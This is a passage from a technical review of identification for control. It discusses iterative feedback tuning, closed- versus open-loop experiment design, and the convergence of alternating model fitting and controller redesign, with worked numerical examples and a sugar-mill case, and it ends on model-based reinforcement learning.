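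Gevers illustrates the gradual approach with the plant 1/(s² + 0.1s + 1) and a PID controller that was initially very sluggish. The loop was supposed to settle within 20 seconds. Tuning the controller to follow a prescribed curve from the start gave a very unsatisfactory response. The tuning succeeded when the criterion excluded the tracking error during the first 80 seconds and each iteration shortened this period by 20 seconds, until it was down to 20. The criterion in virtual reference tuning has a single minimum, but this is not quite the best controller if the controller family does not contain the ideal one. Bazanella and colleagues suggest using this minimum as a starting point for gradient tuning.

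Some plants first respond in the wrong direction, and for these an unsuitable reference model is dangerous. After a unit step in the input, the output of

y(t) = −u(t−1) + 2u(t−2)

drops to −1 before it settles at 1. Control engineers call such a plant non-minimum-phase. If the reference model requires the output to reach its target in one sample, the ideal controller has a pole at 2, and its output can double at every sample. An input that doubles at every sample has no effect on this plant's output, so nobody would notice the growth until the actuator reached its limit. The engineer has to choose a reference model that allows the initial drop. According to Bazanella and colleagues, it is also possible to leave the zeros of the reference model free and fit them along with the controller. But the zero that causes the drop is a property of the plant, so the engineer is then identifying part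 of the plant after all.

Specialists in robust control object that direct tuning cannot guarantee, before a new controller runs, that it will stabilise the loop. The convergence proofs assume that every controller used during tuning does so. Karimi, Mišković and Bonvin concede in *Convergence Analysis of an Iterative Correlation-Based Controller Tuning Method* that this assumption may be rather restrictive for some systems. They recommend testing each new controller on a model before using it, and taking a smaller step if it fails.

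Vinnicombe's distance offers a test without a plant model. The lecture slides *Iterative modeling & control design* apply his inequality to two controllers instead of two plants:

arcsin b(G0, C₂) ≥ arcsin b(G0, C₁) − arcsin δ(C₁, C₂).

The engineer knows both controllers, so the distance between them can be calculated exactly. For the plant 1/(s + 1), a gain of 1 has a margin of 0.707, and the distance between gains of 1 and 2 is 0.316. The inequality guarantees a margin of at least 0.447 at a gain of 2, which is also the true value. The engineer must still estimate the present margin from closed-loop data, and an error in that estimate weakens the guarantee. *Virtual reference feedback tuning for linear discrete time systems with robust stability* instead obtains guarantees from set membership, which assumes hard limits on the noise.

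The special experiment in iterative feedback tuning can also cause trouble because it feeds recorded noise back into the loop, which caused excessive vibration in some flexible mechanical systems. The engineer can scale the special reference down, but halving it doubles the effect of the new disturbance on the estimated derivatives. Alternatively, the engineer can compute the gradient from an identified model of the closed loop during the first iterations, when the controller is still poor, and switch to real experiments once the controller has improved.

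## Whether data for control models should be collected in closed loop

Iterative feedback tuning has to take its data from a running loop, but an engineer who wants a model can leave the present controller on during the experiment or switch it off. For a long time the usual advice was to switch it off. Gevers and colleagues, in their survey of experiment design, recall a "street consensus" against closed-loop experiments, and according to Gevers much of industry still held this belief when identification for control began. Process engineers had never liked opening the loop, which leaves production exposed to disturbances during the experiment, and an unstable plant cannot run in open loop.

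### What feedback does to a simple estimate

There was a good reason for the advice. Under feedback the input is correlated with the noise, which can bias the estimated parameters, as Sobolic (2018) notes. Take a single frequency at which the plant and the controller both have a gain of 1. Then u = (r − v)/2 and y = u + v. An engineer who regresses the output on the input does not get 1 but

1 − 2Φv/(Φr + Φv).

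When the reference signal has nine times the power of the disturbance, the estimate is 0.8. When their powers are equal, it is 0, as if the plant did not respond to its input. With no reference signal, it is −1, the negative inverse of the controller's gain, so the engineer has identified the controller instead of the plant.

Several methods avoid this error. Forssell and Ljung (1999), in *Closed-loop identification revisited*, survey them, and they fall into three groups.

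- The direct method fits a prediction-error model to u and y as if there were no feedback. If the noise model is right, the forecast already includes the part of the disturbance that carries over from earlier samples. Only the newest shock remains in the prediction error, and that shock cannot have influenced an earlier input. If the noise model is wrong, the bias described earlier for control-weighted fits appears.
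- The indirect method recovers the plant from a model of the closed loop, using the known reference and controller, as Pelckmans (2010) describes.
- Joint input-output methods treat u and y as two outputs that the reference drives, and divide one estimated transfer function by the other. In the example, the reference reaches both u and y with a gain of 0.5, and the ratio is 1, the correct plant gain, however strong the disturbance is. The two-stage method belongs to this group.

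Bias therefore does not rule out closed-loop data, although the engineer has to choose the identification method more carefully. It is harder to determine whether an open-loop or a closed-loop experiment leaves less random error.

### Open loop gives the better model

Ljung's variance formula for high model orders, given earlier for open loop, also has a closed-loop version, which gives a simple answer for the model itself. Let Φuʳ be the part of the input power that comes from the excitation signal and Φuᵉ the part that comes from the disturbance through the controller. Then

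Var Ĝ ≈ (n/N) · (Φv/Φu) · (1 + Φuᵉ/Φuʳ)

Var Ĥ ≈ (n/N) · (Φv/λ) · (1 + Φuᵉ/Φuʳ),

where λ is again the variance of the white noise. In open loop Φuᵉ is zero. If a quarter of the input power in a closed loop comes from the disturbance, both variances are a third larger than in an open-loop experiment with the same total input power. The plant formula simplifies to (n/N)·Φv/Φuʳ, so on this theory the input power that the disturbance causes contributes nothing to the accuracy of the plant model.

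Gevers, Ljung and Van den Hof (2000), in *Asymptotic Variance Expressions for Closed-Loop Identification*, showed that the direct method and several indirect and joint methods all have these variances. The direct method attains them only if the model family contains the true noise dynamics as well as the plant, while the other methods attain the same plant variance even with a fixed, wrong noise model. The paper cites later work by Codrons, Anderson and Gevers, who found significant differences between the methods when the controller contains an integrator or a non-minimum-phase zero.

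### Closed loop can give the better controller

A more accurate model does not always lead to a more accurate controller. Consider the plant

y(t) = a·y(t−1) + b·u(t−1) + e(t).

Minimum-variance control keeps the variance of the output as low as possible by setting u = −(a/b)·y, which cancels everything predictable in the next output and leaves only e. The controller depends only on the ratio a/b, so a model that overestimates both coefficients by 10 per cent still gives exactly the right controller.

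Suppose the ideal gain k = a/b is in the loop during the experiment, with an excitation signal r added to the input, so that u = r − k·y. The output becomes y(t) = b·r(t−1) + e(t), with no dependence on y(t−1). If the estimate of this dependence is a small number δ, the new gain is k + δ/b̂. An error in b̂ hardly matters, because it only rescales δ, which is close to zero. In open loop with a white input, the errors in the estimates of a and b are independent, so both affect the ratio of the estimates.

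Gevers and Ljung used the high-order formulas to prove in 1986 that the best experiment for minimum-variance control has the ideal minimum-variance controller in the loop. Under that controller, the power of the excitation does not affect the accuracy of the new controller, although more excitation still improves the model.

Ten years later, Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne (1996), in *For Model-based Control Design, Closed-loop Identification Gives Better Performance*, extended the result to other design methods. They measure the degradation J, the mean square difference between the output under the ideal controller and the output under the controller computed from the model, with the same reference and noise in both loops. Let F_G and F_H be the rates at which the controller at some frequency changes with the plant model and the noise model. With a controller C₁ in the loop during the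 experiment, the mean square error of the new controller is approximately

(n/N) · |H0|² · { |F_H|² + (λ/Φr) · |F_G + (F_G·G0 + F_H·H0)·C₁|² }.

The term |F_H|² is the same for every experiment. The rest of the error is zero if C₁ = −F_G/(F_G·G0 + F_H·H0), which is the ideal controller for both minimum-variance control and model-reference control, where the designer prescribes the closed-loop transfer functions. In open loop, C₁ is zero and this remainder is (λ/Φu)·|F_G|², which disappears only with infinite input power.

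The theorem assumes that the model family contains both the plant and its noise, that the record is long enough for small-error approximations, and that the engineer uses the direct method. The controller at each frequency must be a smooth function of the plant and noise models at that frequency, which generally excludes linear-quadratic-Gaussian and H∞ designs, as well as minimum-variance control of non-minimum-phase plants. The controller must also depend on the noise model, not just the plant model.

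If the design uses only the plant model, F_H is zero and the error is proportional to Φv/Φuʳ. Gevers, Ljung and Van den Hof state that open-loop identification is then optimal, while the 1996 paper recommends a closed-loop experiment with a strong reference, or with a controller that makes |1 + G0C₁| small. Open loop is better when total input power is limited, because none of that power then comes from the disturbance. If the limit is on the excitation signal instead, it may help to use a closed loop that amplifies this signal before it reaches the plant's input.

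Nobody can run the ideal experiment, because the ideal controller depends on the unknown plant. Hjalmarsson and colleagues therefore worked out how close to ideal the controller has to be. At a given frequency, a closed-loop experiment with excitation power Φr beats an open-loop experiment with input power Φu exactly when

|(C₁ − C*)/C*|² < Φr/Φu,

where C* is the best controller to have in the loop. With equal powers, any controller that is off by less than 100 per cent is an improvement on no controller. If the plant tolerates only a quarter of the excitation, the controller has to be within 50 per cent of the best one.

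### Open the loop briefly, then close it

Hjalmarsson and colleagues turned this into an experiment that engineers can carry out. They collect a fraction 1 − α of the samples in open loop, compute the best controller for identification from a preliminary model, and collect the remaining fraction α with that controller running. For a long record, the degradation is

open loop throughout: (γ₁ + γ₂)/N

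open loop, then closed loop: (1/αN) · [γ₁ + γ₃/((1 − α)N)].

Here γ₁ is the part of the error that remains whatever experiment is chosen, γ₂ is the extra error of the open-loop experiment, and γ₃ reflects the errors in the preliminary controller. If γ₂ is nine times γ₁ and the engineer switches halfway, the error of the combined experiment approaches 2γ₁/N for long records, against 10γ₁/N for open loop. For large enough N, the combined experiment has the smaller error for any α above γ₁/(γ₁ + γ₂), even if the closed-loop phase has less excitation than the open-loop phase. The proof also requires the best controller for identification to stabilise the plant, as it does for minimum-variance and model-reference control.

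They tested the scheme with minimum-variance control of a simulated second-order plant,

y(t) = 1.5y(t−1) − 0.7y(t−2) + u(t−1) + 0.5u(t−2) + e(t),

using 1,000 samples per experiment and averaging over 1,000 runs. The excitation was white noise with variance β, which served as the plant's input in open loop and as the reference in closed loop.

| Experiment | Mean degradation, β = 1 | Mean degradation, β = 0.1 |
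|---|---|---|
| Closed loop with the ideal controller | 0.0014 | 0.0029 |
| Open loop | 0.0199 | 0.214 |

Open-loop identification did 14 and 74 times worse. For most values of α, the two-phase experiment performed nearly as well as the ideal one, and the exact switching time had little effect on its performance.

The plant's input had about 9 and 54 times as much variance in closed loop as in open loop. According to a footnote in the paper, a reference signal that equalised the input variances would still leave an improvement of more than 50 per cent, with a much smaller output variance. That comparison is hard to reconstruct. Under the ideal controller the input variance is 5.05 + 3.74β, so the disturbance alone makes it larger than in either open-loop experiment. Because no reference signal can reduce it, equalising the variances would require a stronger open-loop input. Since the error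 is roughly inversely proportional to input power, dividing the open-loop errors by 9 and 54 gives about 0.0022 and 0.0040, against 0.0014 and 0.0029 in closed loop. On this rough estimate closed loop still gives the smaller error, but most of its advantage in the table comes from the extra input power.

The theory's high-order formulas imply that excitation power makes no difference under the ideal controller, but in the simulation the stronger excitation halved the degradation.

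If the open-loop phase of the two-phase experiment is too short, the preliminary model may be so poor that its controller destabilises the plant. This happened in some of the simulated runs. Hjalmarsson and colleagues plotted the number of unstable runs separately and averaged only the stable ones, so the averages leave out the outcomes that would matter most on a real plant.

### What changes for models of finite order

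The formulas behind these theorems assume that the model order tends to infinity, but engineers use models of order two or ten. In 2005, Bombois, Gevers and Scorletti's *Open-loop versus closed-loop identification of Box-Jenkins models* derived variance formulas that require a long data record but not a high model order. In a Box–Jenkins model, which has separate parameters for the plant and the noise, the disturbance that reaches the input through the controller helps to identify the plant, although the high-order formula implies that it does not.

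Suppose an engineer applies as much external input power in open loop as the excitation contributes to the input in closed loop. The high-order formulas predict that both experiments give equally accurate plant models, but the finite-order formulas show that closed-loop data always give the plant model a smaller variance, whichever stabilising controller is running. Bombois and colleagues consider equal external power the fair basis for comparison when the plant normally runs under feedback and the experiment adds only the excitation. But the noise model is always less accurate in closed loop, as the older theory predicted.

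They illustrated this with a first-order plant under an integral controller with a gain of 0.1 or 3. Closed loop had a larger advantage for the plant model at the higher gain, because more of the disturbance then reached the input. Identification runs with 1,000 samples confirmed the formulas.

If the open-loop and closed-loop experiments have the same total input spectrum, the formulas again give more accurate plant estimates in open loop. The inverse covariance of the plant parameters is smaller in closed loop by a term that accounts for estimating the noise model from the same data. Output-error models have no noise parameters, so this term is absent and the two experiments are equally accurate.

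Mårtensson and Hjalmarsson found that, for some systems, open-loop and closed-loop experiments estimate the plant's unstable poles and non-minimum-phase zeros equally well.

### Which signal has to stay small

Many of these disagreements depend on what the engineer holds equal when comparing open-loop and closed-loop experiments, such as input power or output power. Results from the 1970s, recounted by Gevers and colleagues, already suggested this. Open loop gives the smallest confidence ellipsoid when input power is limited. When output power is limited, the best experiment for a simple ARX model uses a minimum-variance controller and white-noise excitation. Agüero and Goodwin (2007), in *Choosing Between Open- and Closed-Loop Experiments in Linear System Identification*, generalised both results without letting the model order grow. They proved that open-loop experiments are optimal for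 a broad class of systems when the input is constrained, and that closed-loop experiments are optimal for a general class when the output power is constrained.

Feedback helps when output power is limited because it can suppress the disturbance, which leaves more of the allowed output power for the experiment. Ljung writes the output spectrum as |G0|²Φu + Φv in open loop and |G0|²Φuʳ + |S0|²Φv in closed loop. Suppose that at some frequency |G0| and Φv are both 1 and the output power may not exceed 1.1. In open loop, this leaves an input power of 0.1 for the experiment. A controller with a sensitivity of 0.1 reduces the disturbance's contribution to 0.01, which leaves 1.09 for the input power that comes from the reference signal. If the limit is below 1, the disturbance alone exceeds it in open loop, so an open-loop experiment is not allowed.

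The first-order plant above shows both effects. Let a = 0.9, b = 1 and λ = 1. The excitation is white, and the closed loop uses the ideal gain. The last column gives N times the variance of the estimated controller gain for long records.

| What is held equal | Experiment | Input variance | Output variance | N × variance of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input variance of 1 | Open loop | 1 | 10.5 | 0.905 |
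| | Closed loop | 1 | 1.1 | 0.905 |
| Input variance of 10 | Open loop | 10 | 57.9 | 0.098 |
| | Closed loop | 10 | 6.1 | 0.165 |
| Output variance of 10.5 | Open loop | 1 | 10.5 | 0.905 |
| | Closed loop | 18.1 | 10.5 | 0.095 |

With an input variance of 1, the open-loop and closed-loop experiments give equally good controllers, but the open-loop experiment disturbs the output almost ten times as much. When both experiments use a stronger input of equal power, open loop gives the better controller. This could not have been predicted from the 1996 theorem, which uses high-order formulas. When the output variance is equal, closed loop is better by a factor of more than nine.

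Gevers's gain-limit example, which opened the section on experiment design, falls under the last case. Both experiments had an output variance of about 47. The certified gain was higher with closed-loop data, and its variance across runs was 0.02, compared with 0.12 for open-loop data.

We can estimate the effect of equal input power by using the large-sample covariance and centring the confidence ellipsoid on the true coefficients. The certified gain is then about 2.07 for the closed-loop experiment and 2.08 for an open-loop experiment with the same input variance, about 65. This calculation is somewhat optimistic, since it gives 1.57 for the original open-loop experiment, where the simulation gave 1.36. Still, it suggests that the whole advantage of the closed-loop experiment comes from the stronger input that feedback makes acceptable. With that input, the open-loop experiment would have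 an output variance of about 1,890, forty times as much, which few plants could tolerate.

The case for closed-loop data is therefore strongest for plants whose output must stay within limits during the experiment, which are the plants engineers most often have to work on. It is weaker for a laboratory device that tolerates large movements but has a small actuator. The statistical results also assume that the model family contains the plant. When it does not, as with restricted-complexity models, the earlier argument about bias still favours a closed loop if the present controller resembles the future one.

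### Data recorded under the present controller

Often the only data available is a record of the plant running as usual. In reinforcement learning the controller is called a policy, and the record consists of states and the actions taken in them. If the record includes everything the policy reacted to, and the disturbances are independent from one step to the next, the correlation problem does not arise, because the action cannot depend on a disturbance that has yet to occur. Ordinary least squares is then consistent. The problem returns if the policy used information that is missing from the record. For example, if an operator sees a cold feed coming and turns up the heat in advance, but the record omits the feed temperature, the heater will look less effective than it is.

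Lack of excitation is a more common difficulty. Suppose the first-order plant has always run under u = −0.5y. Then y(t) = (a − 0.5b)·y(t−1) + e(t), so the data determine only a − 0.5b, which is 0.4. The pairs a = 0.9, b = 1 and a = 1.4, b = 2 fit the data equally well, however long the record is, but the minimum-variance gain is 0.9 for the first and 0.7 for the second. The pair a = 0.4, b = 0 fits too, and it implies that no controller has any effect. Validation on fresh data from the same loop would not distinguish the three models.

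A more complex controller removes the ambiguity. If the input had been u(t) = −0.5y(t−1), the next output would depend on y(t−1) through a and on y(t−2) through −0.5b, and the data would determine both coefficients without any external signal. Changing the gain during the record also removes the ambiguity. Data under gains of 0.5 and 0.8 determine a − 0.5b and a − 0.8b, and hence a and b. Data collected under several successive policies can therefore contain information that is missing from the data for any one of those policies.

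Otherwise the engineer has to add an excitation signal, which in reinforcement learning is random exploration. For this plant, the estimate of b has variance λ/(N·R) when the exploration has variance R. With unit noise and 1,000 samples, R = 0.01 leaves a standard error of 0.32 on a coefficient of 1, and R = 1 reduces it to 0.03. The individual coefficients can be less accurate than this if the present gain is already near the ideal one, because the errors in a and b then largely cancel in the new gain. They do not cancel when the present gain is far from ideal, so the engineer then needs more exploration.

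## Whether alternating model fitting and controller redesign converges

A simple model that suits the present controller may be wrong for the next one. The engineer can record new data, refit the model and redesign the controller again. Researchers proposed several schemes of this kind in the early 1990s. These schemes often improve a poor controller considerably within a few rounds, but in general they do not end at the best controller a simple model can provide.

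### Why one round is not enough

Schrama explained the need for iteration in a short paper in *Selected Topics in Identification, Modelling and Control* (Bosgra and Van den Hof, 1992), a volume of research reports from Delft. Let T(G, C) stand for the four transfer functions of a loop with plant or model G and controller C, and let ‖T‖ be their largest combined amplification at any frequency, which is the inverse of Vinnicombe's stability margin. Then

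‖T(G0, C)‖ ≤ ‖T(Ĝ, C)‖ + ‖T(G0, C) − T(Ĝ, C)‖.

Oomen and Bosgra also use this triangle inequality. Control design makes the first term on the right, the designed loop, small for a given model. Identification makes the second term, the effect of model error, small for a given controller, so the engineer has to alternate between control design and identification.

Alternation alone is not safe, because the second term may grow again if the redesign produces a very different controller. Schrama therefore added an adjustable gain to the design to set the bandwidth of the new loop, and raised the gain a little in each round.

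In Schrama's simulation, the plant had order nine, the models order five and the controllers order four. Over 19 rounds, the design gain rose from 1 to 9.2. The last controller reduced slow disturbances about as well as a fourth-order controller designed from the true plant. The last model matched the plant only between 1 and 2 radians per second. Of the models Schrama compared, it had the worst open-loop match and led to the best controller. A controller designed from the first model, which fitted the open-loop data well, would have destabilised the plant if the design had used the final gain of 9.2.

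This example may not have needed new experiments. A later paper, *On control relevant criteria in H(infinity) identification*, uses only the initial open-loop data to solve several examples from the literature on Schrama's scheme.

### A scheme with weights on both sides

Zang, Bitmead and Gevers (1995), in *Iterative Weighted Least-squares Identification and Weighted LQG Control Design*, adjusted model fitting and controller redesign to suit each other. LQG control is the version of LQR for noisy and incomplete measurements. The aim is to keep the average of y² + λu² low on the real plant, where λ sets the penalty on control effort. The engineer starts with an open-loop model and an ordinary LQG controller, then repeats six steps.

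1. Run the plant under the present controller C, add an excitation signal, and record the data.
2. Filter the data by D = H·Ŝ·√(1 + λ|C|²) and fit a low-order model by least squares. Here H is a fixed noise model, and Ŝ is the sensitivity function computed from the previous model. From the same record, fit a high-order model of the path from the excitation to the plant's input.
3. Switch off the excitation and record the plant's input again. Simulate the new model under the same controller and compare the two input spectra. Their ratio gives a weight, |F|² = Φu/Φû.
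4. Design a new LQG controller on the new model by minimising the average of (Fŷ)² + λ(Fû)².
5. Before running this controller, check that |T̂m| is below 1 at all frequencies, where m is the relative model error and T̂ now contains the new controller. The high-order model from step 2 supplies the necessary estimate.
6. If the check succeeds, install the controller and start the next round. If it fails, keep the old controller and repeat the experiment with D = H and a flat excitation spectrum, which direct the fit towards stability instead of performance.

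The filter D makes fitting the model equivalent to minimizing the difference between the model's loop and the real one, measured in the same units as the control cost. The equivalence is exact if the noise model is right, the excitation has the same spectral shape as the disturbance, and D changes with the model during the fit. In practice the engineer computes D from the previous model and keeps it fixed during the fit.

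The weight F corrects the design for the remaining errors. If the plant's signals have four times the predicted power at some frequency, |F|² is 4 there, and the next controller design puts more weight on that frequency. If they have less power than predicted, the weight falls below 1, and the design can improve performance more at other frequencies. But F is large where the model is poor, and a controller that acts strongly at those frequencies may destabilise the plant, so step 5 checks for this. The check does rely on a high-order model, of order 30 in the simulation below, but it is a model of the closed loop rather than the plant.

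### Six rounds on a simulated plant

Zang and colleagues tested the scheme on a stable fifth-order plant that first responds in the wrong direction. They fitted third-order models to 2,048 samples per round and assumed white noise, although the real disturbance was strongest at high frequencies. The best full-order controller, designed from the true plant and noise, had a cost of 6.38.

| Round | Cost on the plant | Cost on the model |
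|---|---|---|
| 0 (open-loop model) | 11.74 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 9.54 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 8.55 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 7.77 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 7.05 | 1.30 |
| 5 | 6.94 | 1.15 |
| 6 | 6.86 | 1.20 |

The excess over the optimum fell by 91 per cent. The cost on the model hardly changed, so an engineer looking only at simulations of the designed loop would have seen no progress.

The open-loop model looked much closer to the plant than the later ones. At the highest frequency the sampling can represent, the printed transfer functions give a gain of 0.70 for the plant, 0.62 for the open-loop model and about 5.5 for the sixth model. The sixth model's gain is about eight times the plant's where the disturbance is strongest, but its controller is better. Zang and colleagues relate this to the wrong noise model. A designer who assumes white noise has no particular reason to suppress high frequencies, and the sixth model's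 exaggerated gain seems to make up for this.

The improvement is less impressive than it looks because the starting point was poor. With the noise filter given in the paper, the disturbance has a variance of about 6.4 without feedback. The plant is stable, so switching the controller off would have given a control cost about as low as the sixth round's. The first controller made matters worse by amplifying the fastest disturbances by a factor of about 1.4, whereas the sixth reduced them to about 0.7 of their size. The simulation therefore shows that a few rounds can repair a bad design, but it is weaker evidence that they produce a good one.

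### The sugar mill

*The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025) describes how engineers applied the method to a sugar mill at Ingham in Queensland in the mid-1990s. The mill crushes cane to extract the juice. Its controller adjusts the mill's speed and the opening of a flap below the feed chute to keep the torque high without letting the chute overflow or run empty. Cane varieties differ in their mechanical properties, which causes disturbances that last 5 to 15 minutes. The two existing loops, which adjusted the speed based on chute level and the flap based on torque, reacted too slowly.

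The excitation had to be large to show up among these disturbances, at 30 per cent of full scale for the speed and 20 per cent for the flap. The first LQG controller performed disappointingly. Comparing the spectra predicted for its loop with the measured ones showed that the model was poor outside the very low frequencies at which the old controllers had worked. The engineers then designed a weighted controller from the same model and rejected that too after a trial. But it acted faster than the old loops, so an experiment under it gave more informative data. The engineers fitted a second model to these data and used it to design the controller that the mill accepted. This controller rejected disturbances quickly and, as an unplanned benefit, considerably reduced the mill's energy use.

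It is unclear how much of the success came from the alternation. The repeated fits showed that the flap had almost no effect on the torque, contrary to the assumption behind the old loops. The engineers confirmed this by moving the flap with the feedback removed for about eight minutes. The new controller used both inputs to control both outputs, which may explain much of the improvement. The two accounts of the project also differ about the last step. The lecture slides *Iterative modeling & control design* list a further weighted adjustment after the second model, whereas the 2025 article describes the final design as unweighted.

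The mill is nonlinear, so the best linear model of it depends on the operating conditions its controller maintains. This is a reason to run new experiments rather than apply new filters to old data. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* concludes that filtering cannot undo the old controller's effect on the data.

### Where the alternation comes to rest

A plant without dynamics is enough to show what can go wrong. Let the plant be y = u + 1 and the model y = θu, which lacks the constant. The engineer wants to minimise

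(y − 3)² + u².

On the real plant this is (u − 2)² + u², which has its minimum value of 2 at u = 1. The engineer does not know the plant and alternates between two steps. The fitting step sets θ = y/u so that the model reproduces the last measurement. The design step then chooses u to minimise (θu − 3)² + u², which gives u = 3θ/(θ² + 1).

The engineer starts from u = 0.5, measures y = 1.5, fits θ = 3 and designs u = 0.9. This first round reduces the cost from 2.50 to 2.02. Every later round increases it, first to 2.05, then to 2.13 and 2.15, until the alternation settles at u = 1.28 with a cost of 2.16.

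At that point the model has no prediction error. It gives 1.78 × 1.28 = 2.28, exactly the plant's output, but its slope is 1.78 and the plant's slope is 1. The slope determines what the engineer expects from a change in u. The derivative of the cost is

2(y − 3) · dy/du + 2u.

With the model's slope, this is zero at u = 1.28, so the design step leaves the input unchanged. With the true slope, it is 1.12 at the same input, so a smaller input would reduce the cost. The engineer has matched the output at the present input but not how the output changes with the input. The corresponding mistake in a real loop is to match the signals under the present controller but not how they respond when the controller changes.

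Hjalmarsson, Gunnarsson and Gevers (1995), in *Optimality and sub-optimality of iterative identification and control design schemes*, showed that several published schemes have this weakness. When the model is too simple, they need not converge even to a local minimum of the achieved cost. The paper also shows that the schemes are essentially equivalent to optimising the controller directly from data if there is no noise and the achieved output can match the desired output perfectly. The example meets these conditions if the engineer drops the penalty on u. The alternation then moves u from 0.5 to 1, 1.5 and 1.8, and converges to u = 2, where y is exactly 3. The model's slope is still wrong there, at 1.5, but this has no effect because the slope multiplies an error of zero.

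It might seem that the difficulty would disappear if the fit used the control cost as its criterion. Kosut (2001), in *Iterative Adaptive Control*, explains why it does not. Let κ(θ) be the controller designed from the model θ, and let V(θ, C) be the fitting criterion for long records collected under controller C. Each round computes

θ_new = the θ that minimises V(θ, κ(θ_old)).

Suppose the criterion V(θ, κ(θ)) equals the control cost. When the alternation settles, the derivative of V with respect to its first argument is zero, with the data held fixed. At the minimum of the control cost, the total derivative is zero, which includes the effect of θ on the controller and therefore on the data. These conditions generally hold at different values of θ, so the alternation generally doesn't settle at the minimum. They hold at the same θ if the criterion is a mean squared error that reaches zero,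 which is the favourable case of Hjalmarsson and colleagues. Kosut adds that adaptive controllers with slowly changing parameters have the same flaw.

The cost could not rise if both steps minimised the same quantity, each while holding the other's result fixed. Zang and colleagues describe a version of their scheme that does this, using one criterion that combines the designed performance with the model error. But the engineer would need to know the true plant to carry out the fit.

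An alternation may also move away from a resting point. In *Analysis of a Scheme for Iterated Identification and Control*, Åström and Nilsson (1994) treated repeated least-squares fitting and pole-placement design as a recursion in the model's parameters, and asked where it comes to rest and whether those points are stable. According to Zang and colleagues, Åström and Nilsson found both stable and unstable resting points. The example above has one of each. Near the stable point, u = 1.28, each round reduces a small deviation to about 23 per cent of its size. Near the unstable point, u = −0.78, where the cost is 8.34, each round makes a small deviation almost four times as large.

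Bai (1995), in *Can performance be always improved in iterative identification/control designs*, asked whether performance improves after every round, after every fixed number of rounds, or in the long run. For a high-order plant with simpler models, the answer to all three questions was "not always". In the paper's example, the cost rises in every round when the iteration starts at u = 0.9.

### Few rounds and small steps

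The simplest remedy is to stop early. Zang and colleagues report that most of the improvement comes in the first two or three rounds, based on many simulations and on applications to the sugar mill and a flexible robot arm. They warn that the scheme can diverge and advise against continuing it indefinitely. Gevers observed in 2001 that divergence typically occurred only when engineers continued past the first few rounds. But the number of rounds is only a rough guide. In the simulation above, the third and fourth rounds each lowered the cost by more than 0.7, while in the scalar example the second round was already harmful. Measuring the achieved cost after each change and keeping the best controller so far is safer, but it can take time. At the sugar mill, a fair comparison needed more than twelve hours of data.

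A second precaution is to change the controller only a little at a time. If the engineer in the scalar example moves only halfway to each newly designed input, the inputs are 0.70, 0.88, 1.01 and 1.11. The cost falls to 2.0004 at the third step and rises to 2.02 at the fourth, so an engineer who monitors it can stop almost exactly at the optimum. The smaller steps leave the resting point at 1.28.

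Small steps also protect stability. *Caution in Iterative Modeling and Control Design* (Anderson, Bombois and colleagues, 1998) belongs to a line of work that uses stability margins and distances between loops to decide how much the controller can safely change. Vinnicombe's inequality for two controllers can supply the limit. For example, the plant 1/((s + 1)(0.1s + 1)) has a margin of 0.67 under a gain of 1, and the inequality guarantees a margin of at least 0.3 if the gain rises to no more than about 2.7. If the design based on the model has a gain of 100, raising the gain may be right, but the engineer should take the first step and then estimate the margin again. *Iterative modeling & control design* advises checking the margin as well as the cost, because performance alone does not show how close the loop is to instability.

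The windsurfer approach, which Kosut developed in conversations with Brian Anderson, applies the same caution to bandwidth. A beginning windsurfer first makes slow, gentle corrections and learns to make faster ones with experience. Similarly, an engineer can start with a low-gain controller and a model that is accurate only at low frequencies, then increase the bandwidth in stages.

*Iterative controller design* describes the usual procedure. The engineer designs a series of controllers from one model, each with a higher bandwidth than the last, and tries each on the plant. When the loop starts to oscillate, the model is not reliable at the higher frequencies, and the engineer identifies a new one from data that now contain the dynamics the old model lacked.

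The plant with the small extra lag shows how this would work. The model 1/(s + 1) predicts no overshoot at any gain. An engineer who keeps doubling the gain from 1 would see no overshoot at 2, about 2 per cent at 4 and 11 per cent at 8, and would then need to identify a new model. The drawback is that the engineer finds the model's limit by running the plant close to it. Kosut remarks that the moments just before a fall may be the most informative ones, but falling into warm water is less dangerous than losing control of a chemical plant. Kosut later proposed a form of unfalsified control, which avoids some of these trials.

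### Correcting the slope

None of these precautions changes where the alternation settles. In *Using Local and Global Information in Identification for Control*, Jansson and Hjalmarsson (2002) address this with a method that combines a simple model, which can extrapolate to untried controllers, with local information about how sensitive the closed loop is to the model's parameters. They show that the method has the same stationary points as the control cost, and that it converges from nearby starting points if its approximation of the second derivatives is accurate enough.

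A simple version of the idea works in the scalar example. After each measurement, the engineer also makes a small test change in u and finds that the plant's true slope is 1. The engineer then adds a linear term to the model's cost so that its derivative at the present input matches the true derivative. The model now supplies only the curvature of the cost, which determines the step size. The table compares this method with the plain alternation.

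| Round | Plain alternation: input | Cost | With corrected slope: input | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.500 | 0.50 | 2.500 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 2.020 | 0.60 | 2.320 |
| 2 | 1.16 | 2.052 | 0.70 | 2.182 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 2.126 | 0.79 | 2.092 |
| 4 | 1.27 | 2.150 | 0.86 | 2.042 |
| 5 | 1.28 | 2.156 | 0.91 | 2.018 |
| Limit | 1.28 | 2.158 | 1.00 | 2.000 |

The corrected method reaches the optimum, but it takes five rounds to do better than plain alternation did in one, and each round needs an extra test. The steps are too short in this example because the model's slope is too steep, which exaggerates the curvature of the cost. A model that gave too little curvature would make the steps too long, and the method might not converge. Iterative feedback tuning relies on the same kind of slope.

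An engineer with a limited number of experiments could therefore begin with the plain alternation, while extrapolating from the model gives large improvements, and start measuring slopes when the achieved cost stops falling. If the engineer knew that the model lacked a constant, adding it would be better still. Fitting y = θu + c to data at two different inputs recovers the plant exactly, and the next design gives u = 1.

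## What has been carried over to learned dynamics models

Alternating between model fitting and controller redesign can repair a poor controller in a few rounds, but it may converge to the wrong controller when the model is too simple. Reinforcement learning researchers encountered the same problem with learned models. In *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2012) modified the alternation so that they could prove a bound on the performance of the policy it finds. "Agnostic" means that the proof does not assume the model class contains the real system.

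### Data from the current controller

Suppose an engineer fits a model once, to data from an exploration policy, and computes a new policy from it. The new policy will visit different states, where the model may be poor. If the model underestimates the cost of those states, the design step even steers the system towards them. For this procedure Ross and Bagnell prove that

J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + ε_oc + ½(c_π̂ + c_π′) · Λ · ε.

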